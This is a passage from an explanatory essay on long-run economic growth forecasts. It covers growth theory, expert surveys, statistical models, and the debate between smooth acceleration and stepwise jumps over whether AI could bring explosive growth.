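where R is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. Above zero, knowledge makes further discoveries easier, as when a microscope helps medical researchers. Below zero, it makes them harder, perhaps because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

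growth rate of A = θ × R × A^(φ−1)

With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate is constant only if φ is exactly 1, because A^(φ−1) is then always 1. If φ is 0.9, the growth rate falls toward zero as technology advances. If φ is 1.1, growth speeds up and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Similarly, the hyperbolic equation gives exponential growth only when B is exactly zero.

Models in which capital drives growth have the same problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that one standard model of this kind has what economists call a knife-edge condition, where an exponent slightly below 1 eventually leads to diminishing returns and one slightly above 1 sends output to infinity.

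Growth theory supports the 2% trend less than it might appear to. Charles Jones says that modern growth theories were all designed with steady frontier growth in mind, so a model that produces steady growth is not independent evidence that such growth will continue.

Setting φ to 1 also conflicts with the evidence. The equation then makes growth proportional to the number of researchers, which has risen enormously, yet growth has not. In 1995 Charles Jones responded by allowing φ to be below 1, in what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth can still be steady in this theory, provided that the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of discovery. For R × A^(φ−1) to stay constant, R must grow (1 − φ) times as fast as A, so

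long-run growth of A = growth of R / (1 − φ)

If φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If growth in the number of researchers falls to 1%, technology growth eventually falls to 0.5%. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

In lecture slides, Jones (2025) summarises the theory as growth equals research productivity times research effort, with productivity falling and effort rising. His example of a technology with much faster growth is computer chips, at about 35% a year. Philippon cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that it may take 18 times as much research as in the 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Like the TFP slowdown, this figure depends on the measure used. Research productivity has risen a lot if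 it is measured by the number of transistors added each year.

Semi-endogenous theory explains the past 2% trend but gives reason to doubt that it will continue. The number of researchers can grow because the population grows or because a larger share of people go into research, and that share cannot rise forever. Davidson therefore expects economic growth to slow as population growth slows, unless something other than people can do the research. The theory works for a range of values of φ, but it also relies on a coincidence, because it produces steady growth only if the number of researchers has grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time.

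Additive growth is the special case in which φ is zero and the number of researchers is constant. Jones and colleagues accept a value of φ near zero for the economy as a whole. But if φ is zero and the number of researchers grows, the yearly increase in TFP should grow too. They find that it has stayed roughly level since the middle of the twentieth century. Philippon acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that additional researchers may contribute much less than earlier ones, or that their work may be spread over a growing number of products.

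In 1998, the economists Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young each developed the idea of spreading research across products. In Peretto's version, firms improve their own products and must cover a fixed cost to stay in business. When the population doubles, the market for each product grows, and the extra profit attracts new firms with new products until firms are back to their former size. There are then twice as many researchers and twice as many products, so each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Growth depends on researchers per product, so it could stay at 2% even if the population stopped growing.

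This would explain why a much larger research workforce has not produced faster growth, and it gives a reason for the number of products to keep pace with population. But the two have to grow at exactly the same rate. Economic growth speeds up if products multiply more slowly than people, and slows down if they multiply faster. The theory also still requires φ to equal 1 within each product line. The estimate for computer chips is evidence against that, because chips are a single product line in which maintaining the same rate of improvement took much more research. The semi-endogenous account fits this evidence better, so the best-supported explanation of the 2% trend also predicts slower growth as population growth declines.

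### The argument from past technologies

Forecasters can also extend the trend without explaining it. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. Since about 1870, a series of great technologies has transformed the American economy.
2. Income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout.
3. AI is another technology of this kind.
4. So income per person will probably keep growing at about 2% a year.

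Charles Jones (2026) gives the current version of this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but he does not fully accept its conclusion and considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. His lecture slides for the same work include a scenario of rapid acceleration and one called "business as usual", in which AI, like electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet before it, leaves the growth rate unchanged. He adds, in a passage from the published article quoted in *Conversable Economist's Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least (2026)*, that many of these earlier technologies also automated part of the work of research. AI is therefore not the first technology to provide better tools for making discoveries.

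The claim that growth stayed the same despite these important technologies is accurate for the percentage growth rate since 1870, but it depends on that starting date. American growth was about 1% a year in the half-century after 1790, so starting in 1870 leaves out the change that industrialisation brought. If growth is additive, electricity did alter the trend, because the yearly increase in TFP more than tripled around the time electricity came into widespread use.

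The steady growth rate also does not show how much each technology contributed. Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If discoveries get harder, growth without electricity or computers might have fallen well below 2%. AI could then contribute a great deal and still leave growth at 2%, which Jones calls a pessimistic but possible view. It could also fail to make up for slower growth in the number of researchers, and growth would then fall.

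Most of the disagreement is about whether AI is a technology of the same kind. Those who think it is usually point to what economists call weak links. Production involves many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that improve slowly limit total output. Suppose an economy has two tasks, in amounts a and b, and its output is 1 / (1/a + 1/b). With one unit of each, output is 0.5. If a rises to 100 million and b stays at 1, output rises only to about 1. Jones uses computing as his real example. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

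Benjamin Jones, another growth economist, made the same point in a review of Davidson's report. The sectors that improve fastest tend to become a smaller part of the economy, so their further progress matters less and less to total growth. In 2018, for example, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Advances like this have made food cheap, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Jones therefore considers 30% growth very unlikely, though he says that automating every task could in theory change that.

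In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. The estimate is rough, partly because they used an AI research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when. It still supports the comparison with earlier technologies, since it implies that the 2% trend already includes the effects of a great deal of automation.

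In their simulations, growth speeds up instead of staying at 2%, because automation yields new ideas, which make more automation possible. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but income reaches infinity around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Treating AI as a continuation of past automation therefore gives a growth forecast that is close to the historical trend but rises over time, and that depends heavily on how fast the remaining tasks are automated.

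Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes how long they will last. In the fastest scenario it discusses from Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Davidson, replying to Benjamin Jones, argued that expert thinking is so scarce that output could rise enormously before other bottlenecks matter much. Past technologies took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, so they would be a poor guide if AI could replace human labour altogether.

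## World output since 1900 and the forecasts fitted to it

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Its growth has been much less steady than that of frontier income, and a large part of it came from population growth. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) compiles records of income per person for 113 countries, which produced 96% of world output in 2017. The table combines its averages with standard estimates of world population: 1.6 billion in 1900, 2.07 billion in 1930, 3.03 billion in 1960, 5.3 billion in 1990 and 7.6 billion in 2017. The table's figures are in percentage points a year.

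| Period | Population | Frontier (United States, per person) | Catch-up (the remainder) | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 1931–1960 | 1.3 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 3.2 |
| 1961–1990 | 1.9 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| 1991–2017 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Population growth accounts for 40% to 50% of the total in every period. Frontier growth accounts for more than 60% until 1990 and a little under half after that. Catch-up is negative for most of the century because average world income grew more slowly than American income. It was negative even from 1961 to 1990, when income per person grew by 2.9% a year in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Population was growing fastest in poor countries, which lowers the world average even if every country is getting richer. The world as a whole has gained on the United States only since 1990. Over that period, income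 per person has grown by 3.0% a year outside the OECD and 1.4% inside it.

Thirty-year averages also obscure the peak in growth. In Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% from 1973 to 2001. The line on a logarithmic graph therefore steepens until about 1970 and then becomes less steep. The early part of the line is less certain, because Müller and colleagues have data for at most 52 countries in any year before 1950.

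Extending the 3% average to 2100 assumes that population growth and growth in income per person will keep adding up to 3%. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would be about 10.2 billion in 2100, which implies average growth of about 0.3% a year between now and then. World income per person would then have to grow by 2.7% a year, faster than in any period in the table.

### Growth that returns to a constant

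Economists who make statistical forecasts for the next century usually avoid this problem by forecasting income per person and treating population separately. Much of the demand for these forecasts comes from climate policy. Carbon dioxide emitted today does damage for centuries, and the size of the future economy affects both emissions and the damage from warming.

In its simplest form, the core equation of these forecasts is

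growth = μ + d

where μ is a constant long-run average and d is a deviation that fades. Each year's deviation is a fraction ρ of the previous year's, plus a new random shock. Future shocks average zero, so the expected growth rate h years from now is

μ + ρ^h × (current growth − μ)

If ρ is 0.993, half of any deviation from μ remains after 100 years. With μ at 1.9% and growth starting at 1.4% a year, expected growth is 1.65% after 100 years and about 1.8% after 200.

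Müller and colleagues apply this equation to the growth trend of a "global factor", which follows average income in the OECD. They first remove all movements shorter than about 15 years, which reduces a country's 118 annual figures to 17 numbers describing its slow swings. The factor's growth rate is the slowly drifting trend plus short-lived noise. Each country's income also drifts relative to the factor. These gaps typically take about two centuries to halve, and countries drift toward a level only about half of average OECD income, so catch-up adds little to the world forecast.

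The central forecast is that world income per person will grow by an average of 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, with a two-thirds chance that the average falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. Income per person would reach about 3 times its current level at the bottom of that range and about 19 times at the top.

But the model cannot represent lasting acceleration, whatever data a forecaster fits it to. Expected growth always lies between the current rate and the long-run average. The size of the economy does not appear in the equation, so a larger economy does not tend to grow faster, unlike in Roodman's model.

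The equation would forecast slowing growth even if it were fitted to Roodman's 12,000-year series, the longest available record of accelerating growth. Growth over that series averages about 0.09% a year, so today's 3% would count as a very large upward deviation. If deviations halve every century, expected growth falls to about 1.5% in 100 years.

If deviations last forever (ρ equal to 1), the expected growth rate stays where it is today, and rises and falls are equally likely. Müller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty About Long-Run Prediction* (2016) sets out a method that lets average growth wander in roughly this way, but it assumes that the changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus used this kind of low-frequency method for a forecast they published in 2018 alongside a survey of experts. This method can produce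 a wide range of growth rates, but not growth that speeds up because the economy has become larger.

The width of the range also depends heavily on judgement about how far trend growth typically departs from its long-run average, because 118 years of data contain too few slow swings to measure this. Müller and colleagues assumed in advance that the standard deviation of trend growth was between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points, and fitting the model to the data barely changed their estimate. Shifting the assumption toward smaller values by half narrowed the two-thirds range for world growth to about 1.5–2.9%, while shifting it toward larger values by the same proportion widened the range to 0.7–3.1%.

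They say that other forecasters might reasonably assume something else. But even at the largest value they allowed, trend growth of 30% a year would be 14 standard deviations above the average, so the model all but excludes explosive growth before anyone fits it to the data.

Forecasts of this type are still used. Müller, Stock and Watson still find very wide uncertainty over 100 years in the journal version of their model, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022). *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses projections of roughly 300 years whose growth component is descended from this model. Callum Jones and his co-authors tested a newer alternative, the additive model, in 2026, but it has no mechanism for acceleration either.

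### Asking experts instead

The survey began as part of a climate project. For *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (2015), Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues needed a probability distribution for growth to 2100 and doubted that they could derive one from history alone. They thought growth was non-stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour changes over time, and cited world growth of 0.6% a year in the 18th century, 1.9% in the 19th and 3.7% in the 20th. They label these rates as per person, but the rates match total output in their source, Brad De Long's series.

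Leading economists nominated the panel. *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2013) had listed possible groups to draw on, including specialists in growth, trade and development; climate modellers; and a standing panel of economists at the University of Chicago's business school, but not technology forecasters. The team began sending the survey to 25 experts in the summer of 2014 and had 11 complete replies by June 2015.

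The experts saw growth rates for 1900 to 2000 from two historical datasets. A warm-up section included a warning about overconfidence. They then gave five percentiles for average growth in income per person, for the world and for groups of countries, over 2010–2050 and 2010–2100. The highest was the 90th percentile, the rate they thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding. They also explained their reasoning and described major shocks that could raise or lower growth, so they had some opportunity to mention a technological upheaval. Davidson reports that they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

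*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2016) gives a combined forecast of 2.06% annual growth to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. The 2018 publication rounds these figures to 2.1% and 1.1 points. The forecast is close to the central forecast of Müller and colleagues, but the two are hardly independent because both draw on the same century of growth.

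The experts behind the combined figure disagree widely. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives a fitted bell curve for each of the first 11 experts. One centres on annual growth of 0.6% with a standard deviation of 2.16 points, which implies a 39% chance that the average person will be poorer in 2100 than in 2010. Another centres on 2.34% with a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, which implies about a 5% chance that growth over the 90 years will average less than 2.0% or more than 2.7%. That much confidence seems hard to justify.

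The most optimistic curve centres on 4.3% and has a 90th percentile of about 5.8%. Davidson, working from the final publication, puts every expert's 90th percentile below 5%. The difference may arise because a fitted curve need not match an expert's answers exactly. Both sets of figures put every 90th percentile below 6%.

The team combined the experts' forecasts by averaging their answers at each percentile. This gives the spread of a typical expert's forecast and leaves out much of the disagreement between experts. For that early sample, treating each of the 11 curves as equally likely to be right would raise the standard deviation from 1.15 points to about 1.6.

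### Twenty-five standard deviations

Growth of 30% a year is far outside the combined forecast:

(30 − 2.06) / 1.12 ≈ 25 standard deviations

On a bell curve, the chance of a result at least that high is about 10⁻¹³⁷. The experts' answers stop at the 90th percentile, and everything beyond that comes from the curve that Gillingham and colleagues fitted to them. They chose this common type of curve partly because it made their simulations easy to run. They found that it fitted the five percentiles well, but this fit tests only the middle of the distribution.

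Other curves fit the middle of the forecast nearly as well. Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom is also symmetrical with a single peak, but its tails shrink much more slowly. If it has the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as the combined forecast, its 75th percentile is 2.7% instead of 2.8%, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in any guess about 2100. Yet it puts the chance of growth above 30% at about 1 in 2,700. The enormous gap between the two curves' figures for that chance comes entirely from the choice of curve, and neither figure is a sensible estimate of the chance of explosive growth.

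The calculation is also a poor test of explosive growth, because the survey asked about average growth over 90 years and explosive growth need not last that long. If income per person grew by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the next ten years, growth from 2010 to 2100 would average only 4.8% a year, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the combined forecast. Even under the bell curve, the probability of an average at least that high is nearly 1%.

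An expert could therefore have expected a short period of explosive growth late in the century and still have given unremarkable answers. Davidson notes that the answers are compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, though he doubts that the experts had this in mind. He is probably right, since their central forecasts and the data they had both suggest that they were thinking about ordinary growth. The survey is good evidence that these economists did not expect explosive growth, but very weak evidence of how unlikely they thought it was.

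### Why start in 1900?

The most obvious reason to begin in 1900 is better data. Many countries have usable annual records for the 20th century, but there are none for the early millennia of Roodman's series. Starting in 1900 also avoids comparing the modern economy with one in which most people farmed and extra food led to larger families. By 1900, industry and organised research were already important in the leading economies, and birth rates there were falling.

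Defenders of this starting date can add that growth has shown no sign of accelerating since about 1970, but the growth rate in the table nearly doubles between the first period and the third. They could argue more carefully that growth rose and then fell back, as one would expect if it fluctuates around a constant. But population growth and postwar rebuilding may instead have raised growth temporarily, which would explain the pattern equally well. In that case, there is no particular reason to expect growth to return to the average for the whole period.

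Davidson would give the recent record more weight for near-term forecasts and the longer record increasing weight at longer horizons. This is a sensible compromise because next year's economy will almost certainly work much like this year's, but that becomes less certain over 74 years.

Critics of the 1900 starting date reply that data from within one regime, a period in which growth follows the same rules, contain little information about when the regime will end. Suppose, for example, that new regimes begin at random, on average once every 200 years. The chance of none between 1900 and 2026 is then about 53%, and the chance of at least one between 2026 and 2100 is about 31%. If they begin once every 1,000 years on average, these chances are about 88% and 7%.

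The lack of a regime change since 1900 therefore favours the slower rate by a factor of only 1.7. Forecasters often start at 1900 because growth since then looks like a single regime, so even that factor may be too high. A new regime need not bring faster growth, so 31% and 7% are not probabilities of explosive growth. Choosing between them requires evidence from before 1900 or a theory of what caused earlier regime changes.

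## Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The world economy grows far faster now than it did in ancient times, and this increase could have happened in two ways. Growth may have sped up gradually over thousands of years, as in the hyperbolic equation. Or it may have stayed at a roughly constant, low rate for long periods and jumped to a much higher one only a few times. Extending a smooth curve gives a date for the next acceleration, but a step change at the industrial revolution does not. Growth clearly rose after 1500, so the evidence that could distinguish the two histories comes mostly from before then, when the data are worst.

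### How historians estimate the ancient economy

The $1.6 billion figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person. Historians estimate such populations from a few ancient censuses and judgements about how many people the land could support under a given way of life. Roodman takes error ranges for the population totals from a database that climate researchers use: ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. At ±100%, the population in 10,000 BCE could have been anywhere from near zero to 8 million.

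Published totals seldom differ by more than 30%, but this is largely because their authors relied on one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the main series to their sources. Kremer took most of his figures from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison drew heavily on it for the years before 1500. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

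The income figures are even less reliable. De Long noticed that from the early 19th century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and used this relationship to estimate incomes back to 1 million BCE. For the years 1 to 1000, his method gives a rise from $404 to $494, but Roodman points out that Maddison later estimated a slight fall, from $467 to $453. Interpolation is a separate problem, because values filled in between benchmark years add no new information about growth but can make the record look smoother and more detailed than it is.

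These errors are large enough to remove the acceleration before 1500. Kremer's population figures are 4 million for 10,000 BCE, 170 million for the year 1 and 425 million for 1500, so growth averaged 0.037% a year up to the year 1 and 0.061% a year from then to 1500. The table keeps the first and last figures and gives the population in the year 1 that would put all three points on a smooth curve with a given scale effect, B.

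| B | Population in the year 1 (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 (exponential growth) | 231 |
| 0.2 | 170 |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate for output) | 77 |
| 1 (Kremer's theory) | 29 |

An error of 75% either way gives a range of 43 to 298 million, which is consistent with both exponential growth and Roodman's estimate. The low figures are hard to believe because a census in the year 2 counted nearly 60 million people in China alone. The high figure is believable, since Maddison put the world total at about 230 million. So population data from before 1500 give little support for steady acceleration. If B was about 0.55, bad luck must have slowed growth between the years 1 and 1500, a period that included the fall of Rome and the Black Death.

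### Garfinkel's case for a step change

Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, so the data are compatible with exponential growth, but the upper end is close to Roodman's population estimate of 0.56. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because he considered the data so unreliable.

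He therefore looked for evidence outside the standard books. Archaeologists can date charcoal, bones and seeds by their radioactive carbon, and a large number of remains from one period suggests a large population. In several regions, the counts surge within a particular millennium, which archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming there. These surges look more like jumps than steady acceleration.

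The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in an exchange below Garfinkel's summary. He noted that the surges came at different times in different places, and that random variation around a smooth trend would also produce surges. He also doubted that the counts track population reliably when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel conceded that there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two histories. Genetic data are no substitute because they measure effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity and can fall even as the number of people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another.

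Much of Garfinkel's case is instead based on how economies worked. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, as food for workers and animals or as firewood, so the supply of fertile land limited almost every kind of production. Fossil fuels removed that limit. He recalls from one economic history that Chinese growth between 200 and 1800 came mostly from new crops, reclaimed land and better use of resources, with machines playing a minor part.

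He also points out that the industrial revolution happened in Britain rather than China, which had about 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology. Historians think China made almost no technological progress in the same period. This is a problem for any theory in which a country's growth depends mainly on its own population. It is less of a problem if ideas spread between countries, because world population could then influence when a breakthrough came without determining where. But Garfinkel also cites modern Korea, where the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's for long periods. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth far below its potential, and removing them can produce a surge.

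The step change Garfinkel has in mind took several centuries, from about 1500 into the 19th century. American crops such as potatoes and maize first raised population in Europe and Asia. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, growing trade then raised English wages, which made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Coal mattered little to growth before the 19th century, so it cannot explain the earlier part of the change. Garfinkel leans toward this history but considers the smooth one about as plausible, and he mainly concludes that nobody knows much about growth rates before 1500.

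### What counts as a better fit

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value is enough for an explosion. Rejecting a B of 1 therefore refutes Kremer's version of the theory but not explosive growth. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes the long record with values of 0.5 to 0.75. The size of B still affects the date of the explosion. With growth at 3% a year, a B of 0.55 puts it 61 years away, while the 0.2 that fits Kremer's three population figures puts it 167 years away.

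Roodman's other objection was that nobody can say which history fits better without first saying how growth departs from its trend. Suppose a model says that

output = f(t) + e

where f(t) is some curve and e is the error. With no restriction on e, every curve fits perfectly, and Roodman remarks that f could even be the outline of the Manhattan skyline. Statisticians therefore usually assume that errors average zero and are independent of one another. Under that assumption, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 fits badly, because output has been above it ever since.

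The slow growth between the years 1 and 1500 is stronger evidence against smooth acceleration under some error models than others. If output varies randomly around a fixed curve, 15 slow centuries are strong evidence against that curve. In Roodman's model, a plague or an invention changes all later growth, so long slow periods are less surprising. But he agrees that his model fits poorly around the industrial revolution, and he finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes.

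He also complains that he has seen no simple equation that produces such episodes from the state of the economy. Garfinkel points to models that do produce a transition, for example by having industry overtake farming once technology is advanced enough. These models are more complicated than Roodman's, and economists designed many of them to reproduce the industrial revolution, so their success is weak evidence.

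Christiano's argument is about the number of parameters, the quantities adjusted to fit a model to the data. A history with three exponential phases needs six parameters: a starting level, three growth rates and the two dates when the rate changes. A hyperbolic curve needs only a starting level, s and B. The six-parameter model will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so a fair comparison has to penalise it for its extra parameters.

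Suppose a change in the growth rate could have come in any of 100 centuries, but the data fit well only if it came in one of five. Someone who didn't know the date in advance would have given those five centuries a 5% chance. Uncertainty about the date alone should therefore make the model's probability 20 times lower than its fit with the best date would imply. The other extra parameters add their own penalties.

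Another participant in the exchange found this argument only mildly convincing, since knowledge of what causes growth could easily outweigh such a penalty. For example, historians have independent reasons to think the switch to fossil fuels was important. Garfinkel adds that when a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but he suspects that extending it usually gives poor predictions. Good data from before 1500 could settle the matter. Because the existing data are so poor, the answer depends heavily on how much a forecaster trusts simple equations compared with historians' accounts of what changed.

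Christiano also thinks Garfinkel gives the centuries before 1500 too much weight. In Roodman's series, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. If growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings, the last five centuries are at least as informative as the previous 115. The growth rate rose over most of those five centuries, which doesn't fit a sudden switch between two constant rates. But as Garfinkel replied, a transition lasting several centuries would produce much the same pattern, so this evidence counts only against abrupt jumps.

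### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate English productivity over six centuries. The simplest version of their method starts from the equation

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers and α measures how much output depends on land. With unchanged productivity, wages rise when there are fewer workers, because each has more land. If wages and population rise together, productivity has probably improved.

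The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues halved the English population by 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity grew little in between. During the 17th century, wages and population began to rise together.

| Period | Productivity growth (% per decade) | 95% range |
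|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 1600–1800 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1810–1860 | 5 | 3 to 8 |

These estimates are consistent with a transition that took centuries, though they put its start around 1600, about a century later than Garfinkel does. They also don't rule out slow acceleration before 1600. Kremer's population data imply that productivity grew only about 0.2% per decade between 1200 and 1500, if land received a third of output, and Bouscasse and colleagues note that growth this slow is within their margin of error. Their method assumes a constant average growth rate between breaks, so a gradual acceleration after 1600 would appear in the table as jumps.

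The estimates also allow for a decline in how much output depended on land. Before 1760, 1% more land would have raised output by about 0.54%. By 1860 the figure was 0.29%, largely because steam engines ran on coal rather than on anything grown on land. When Bouscasse and colleagues leave this change out, estimated productivity growth after 1800 is 16% per decade instead of 5%. Much of the acceleration in English output therefore came from this weaker dependence on land, as Garfinkel's account suggests. A supporter of the smooth curve could answer that the steam engine was more likely to be invented in a larger economy.

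Other researchers have reached very different estimates for the same country. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, while Robert Allen estimates that farming productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 95% for the whole economy over the same period. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors find slow growth in British income per person from as early as 1270. Because experts disagree this much about one of the world's best-documented economies, we can't expect precise growth rates for the whole world before 1500.

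England also had less than 1% of the world's people in 1600, and a sudden change in a small economy can look gradual in the world total. Suppose a region with 1% of world output jumps overnight to growth of 2% a year, while the rest of the world keeps growing at 0.1%. World growth is then 0.12% at first, 0.22% after a century, 0.7% after two centuries and 1.5% after three. A forecaster who looked only at the world total would see a smooth acceleration, even though no region's growth rate had changed since the jump.

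### Hanson's growth phases

The economist Robin Hanson modelled all of economic history in roughly this way. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, treats world output as a combination of parts that each grow at a constant rate. The fastest part starts out tiny and eventually dominates. The simplest combination is a sum, but Hanson prefers a formula that also lets the speed of each transition vary:

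output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old part of the economy, y is the new part, and a controls how abrupt the transition is. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, output equals whichever part is bigger, so the change is instantaneous. When a is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which makes the industrial revolution much more gradual.

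| Phase | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | More than 9.2 |

The doubling time became about 246 times shorter with farming and 144 times shorter with industry. If another phase brought a similar change, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that the industrial phase would last for about as many doublings as earlier phases. Using the number of doublings in the hunting and farming phases gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had passed or nearly passed when he first wrote the paper. He got 2072 by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier phase, and dates from 2067 to 2120 by counting doublings differently. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later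 post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

This forecast rests on only two transitions between human economies. The third comparison involves brain size, which Hanson admits is not directly comparable with output. The data for the hunting phase are also very doubtful. Hanson's starting figure of about 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence, but Roodman objects that such evidence covers only the breeding population from which modern humans descend. Hanson's next figure, half a million people around 750,000 BCE, comes from a calculation that seems to contain an arithmetic error. Multiplying the area and density in the original paper gives 9.65 million people, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE.

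Hanson's three-phase model fits his data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three, so Christiano's objection applies. Roodman's objection also applies, because Hanson measures errors around a fixed path. The model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. Its formula makes growth at the midpoint of a transition the average of the old and new rates, which implies nearly 6% a year around 2020. Actual world growth has been about half that. Anyone who rejects the smooth curve because growth hasn't accelerated since about 1970 has a similar reason to reject Hanson's version of the jumps.

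### The chance of another jump

If growth rose because particular barriers disappeared, the smooth curve's forecast for this century loses most of its support. The formula for the years left before an explosion assumes that a larger economy grows faster, by the same rule in 5000 BCE as today. Without that rule, the past record gives no basis for predicting an explosion in 2047 or at any other date. But past jumps do not mean that growth will stay at its present rate, because whatever allowed them might happen again.

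Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that a history of distinct phases would weaken the case for explosive growth this century but not overturn it, as he writes in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog, Cold Takes. He sees no strong reason, though, for phases to follow a regular pattern. Roodman notes that Hanson's reasoning, taken further, also leads to explosive growth, because if each phase is much faster than the one before, several could follow in quick succession.

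Garfinkel suggests a simpler outside view, that growth has jumped twice and may well jump again. He puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50% but sets no deadline. The estimated chance of a jump by 2100 depends on whether forecasters count years or doublings of output. Hanson's record contains two jumps in about two million years, which implies a chance of less than 0.01% over the next 74 years. The same two jumps occurred over about 26 doublings. At 3% annual growth, world output would double just over three times by 2100, which implies a chance of about 22%.

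Counting doublings makes more sense if people discover new ways of producing things more often when the economy is larger, as Hanson suggests. Even then, two events are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% range for the underlying rate corresponds to a chance of 3% to 59%. A jump as large as either of the earlier ones would take growth well past 30% a year.

Ruling out another jump therefore requires an argument about causes. One participant in the exchange with Garfinkel proposed that the number of possible transformative inventions is limited and that people made most of them in the past 200 years, in which case growth will eventually fade. Roodman also gives significant weight to the possibility that the jumps are over.

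## Why the trends give such different probabilities of explosive growth

Counting past jumps gives a moderate chance of another by 2100, whereas Roodman's smooth curve makes explosive growth by then almost certain and forecasts fitted to the years since 1900 make it almost impossible. Anyone who extends "the trend" has to decide:

- whether to measure total output or output per person
- whether to follow the whole world or only the richest economies
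- in which year the data should begin
- which shapes the fitted curve may take
- whether the slow growth of recent decades is a temporary shortfall or the point from which future growth starts

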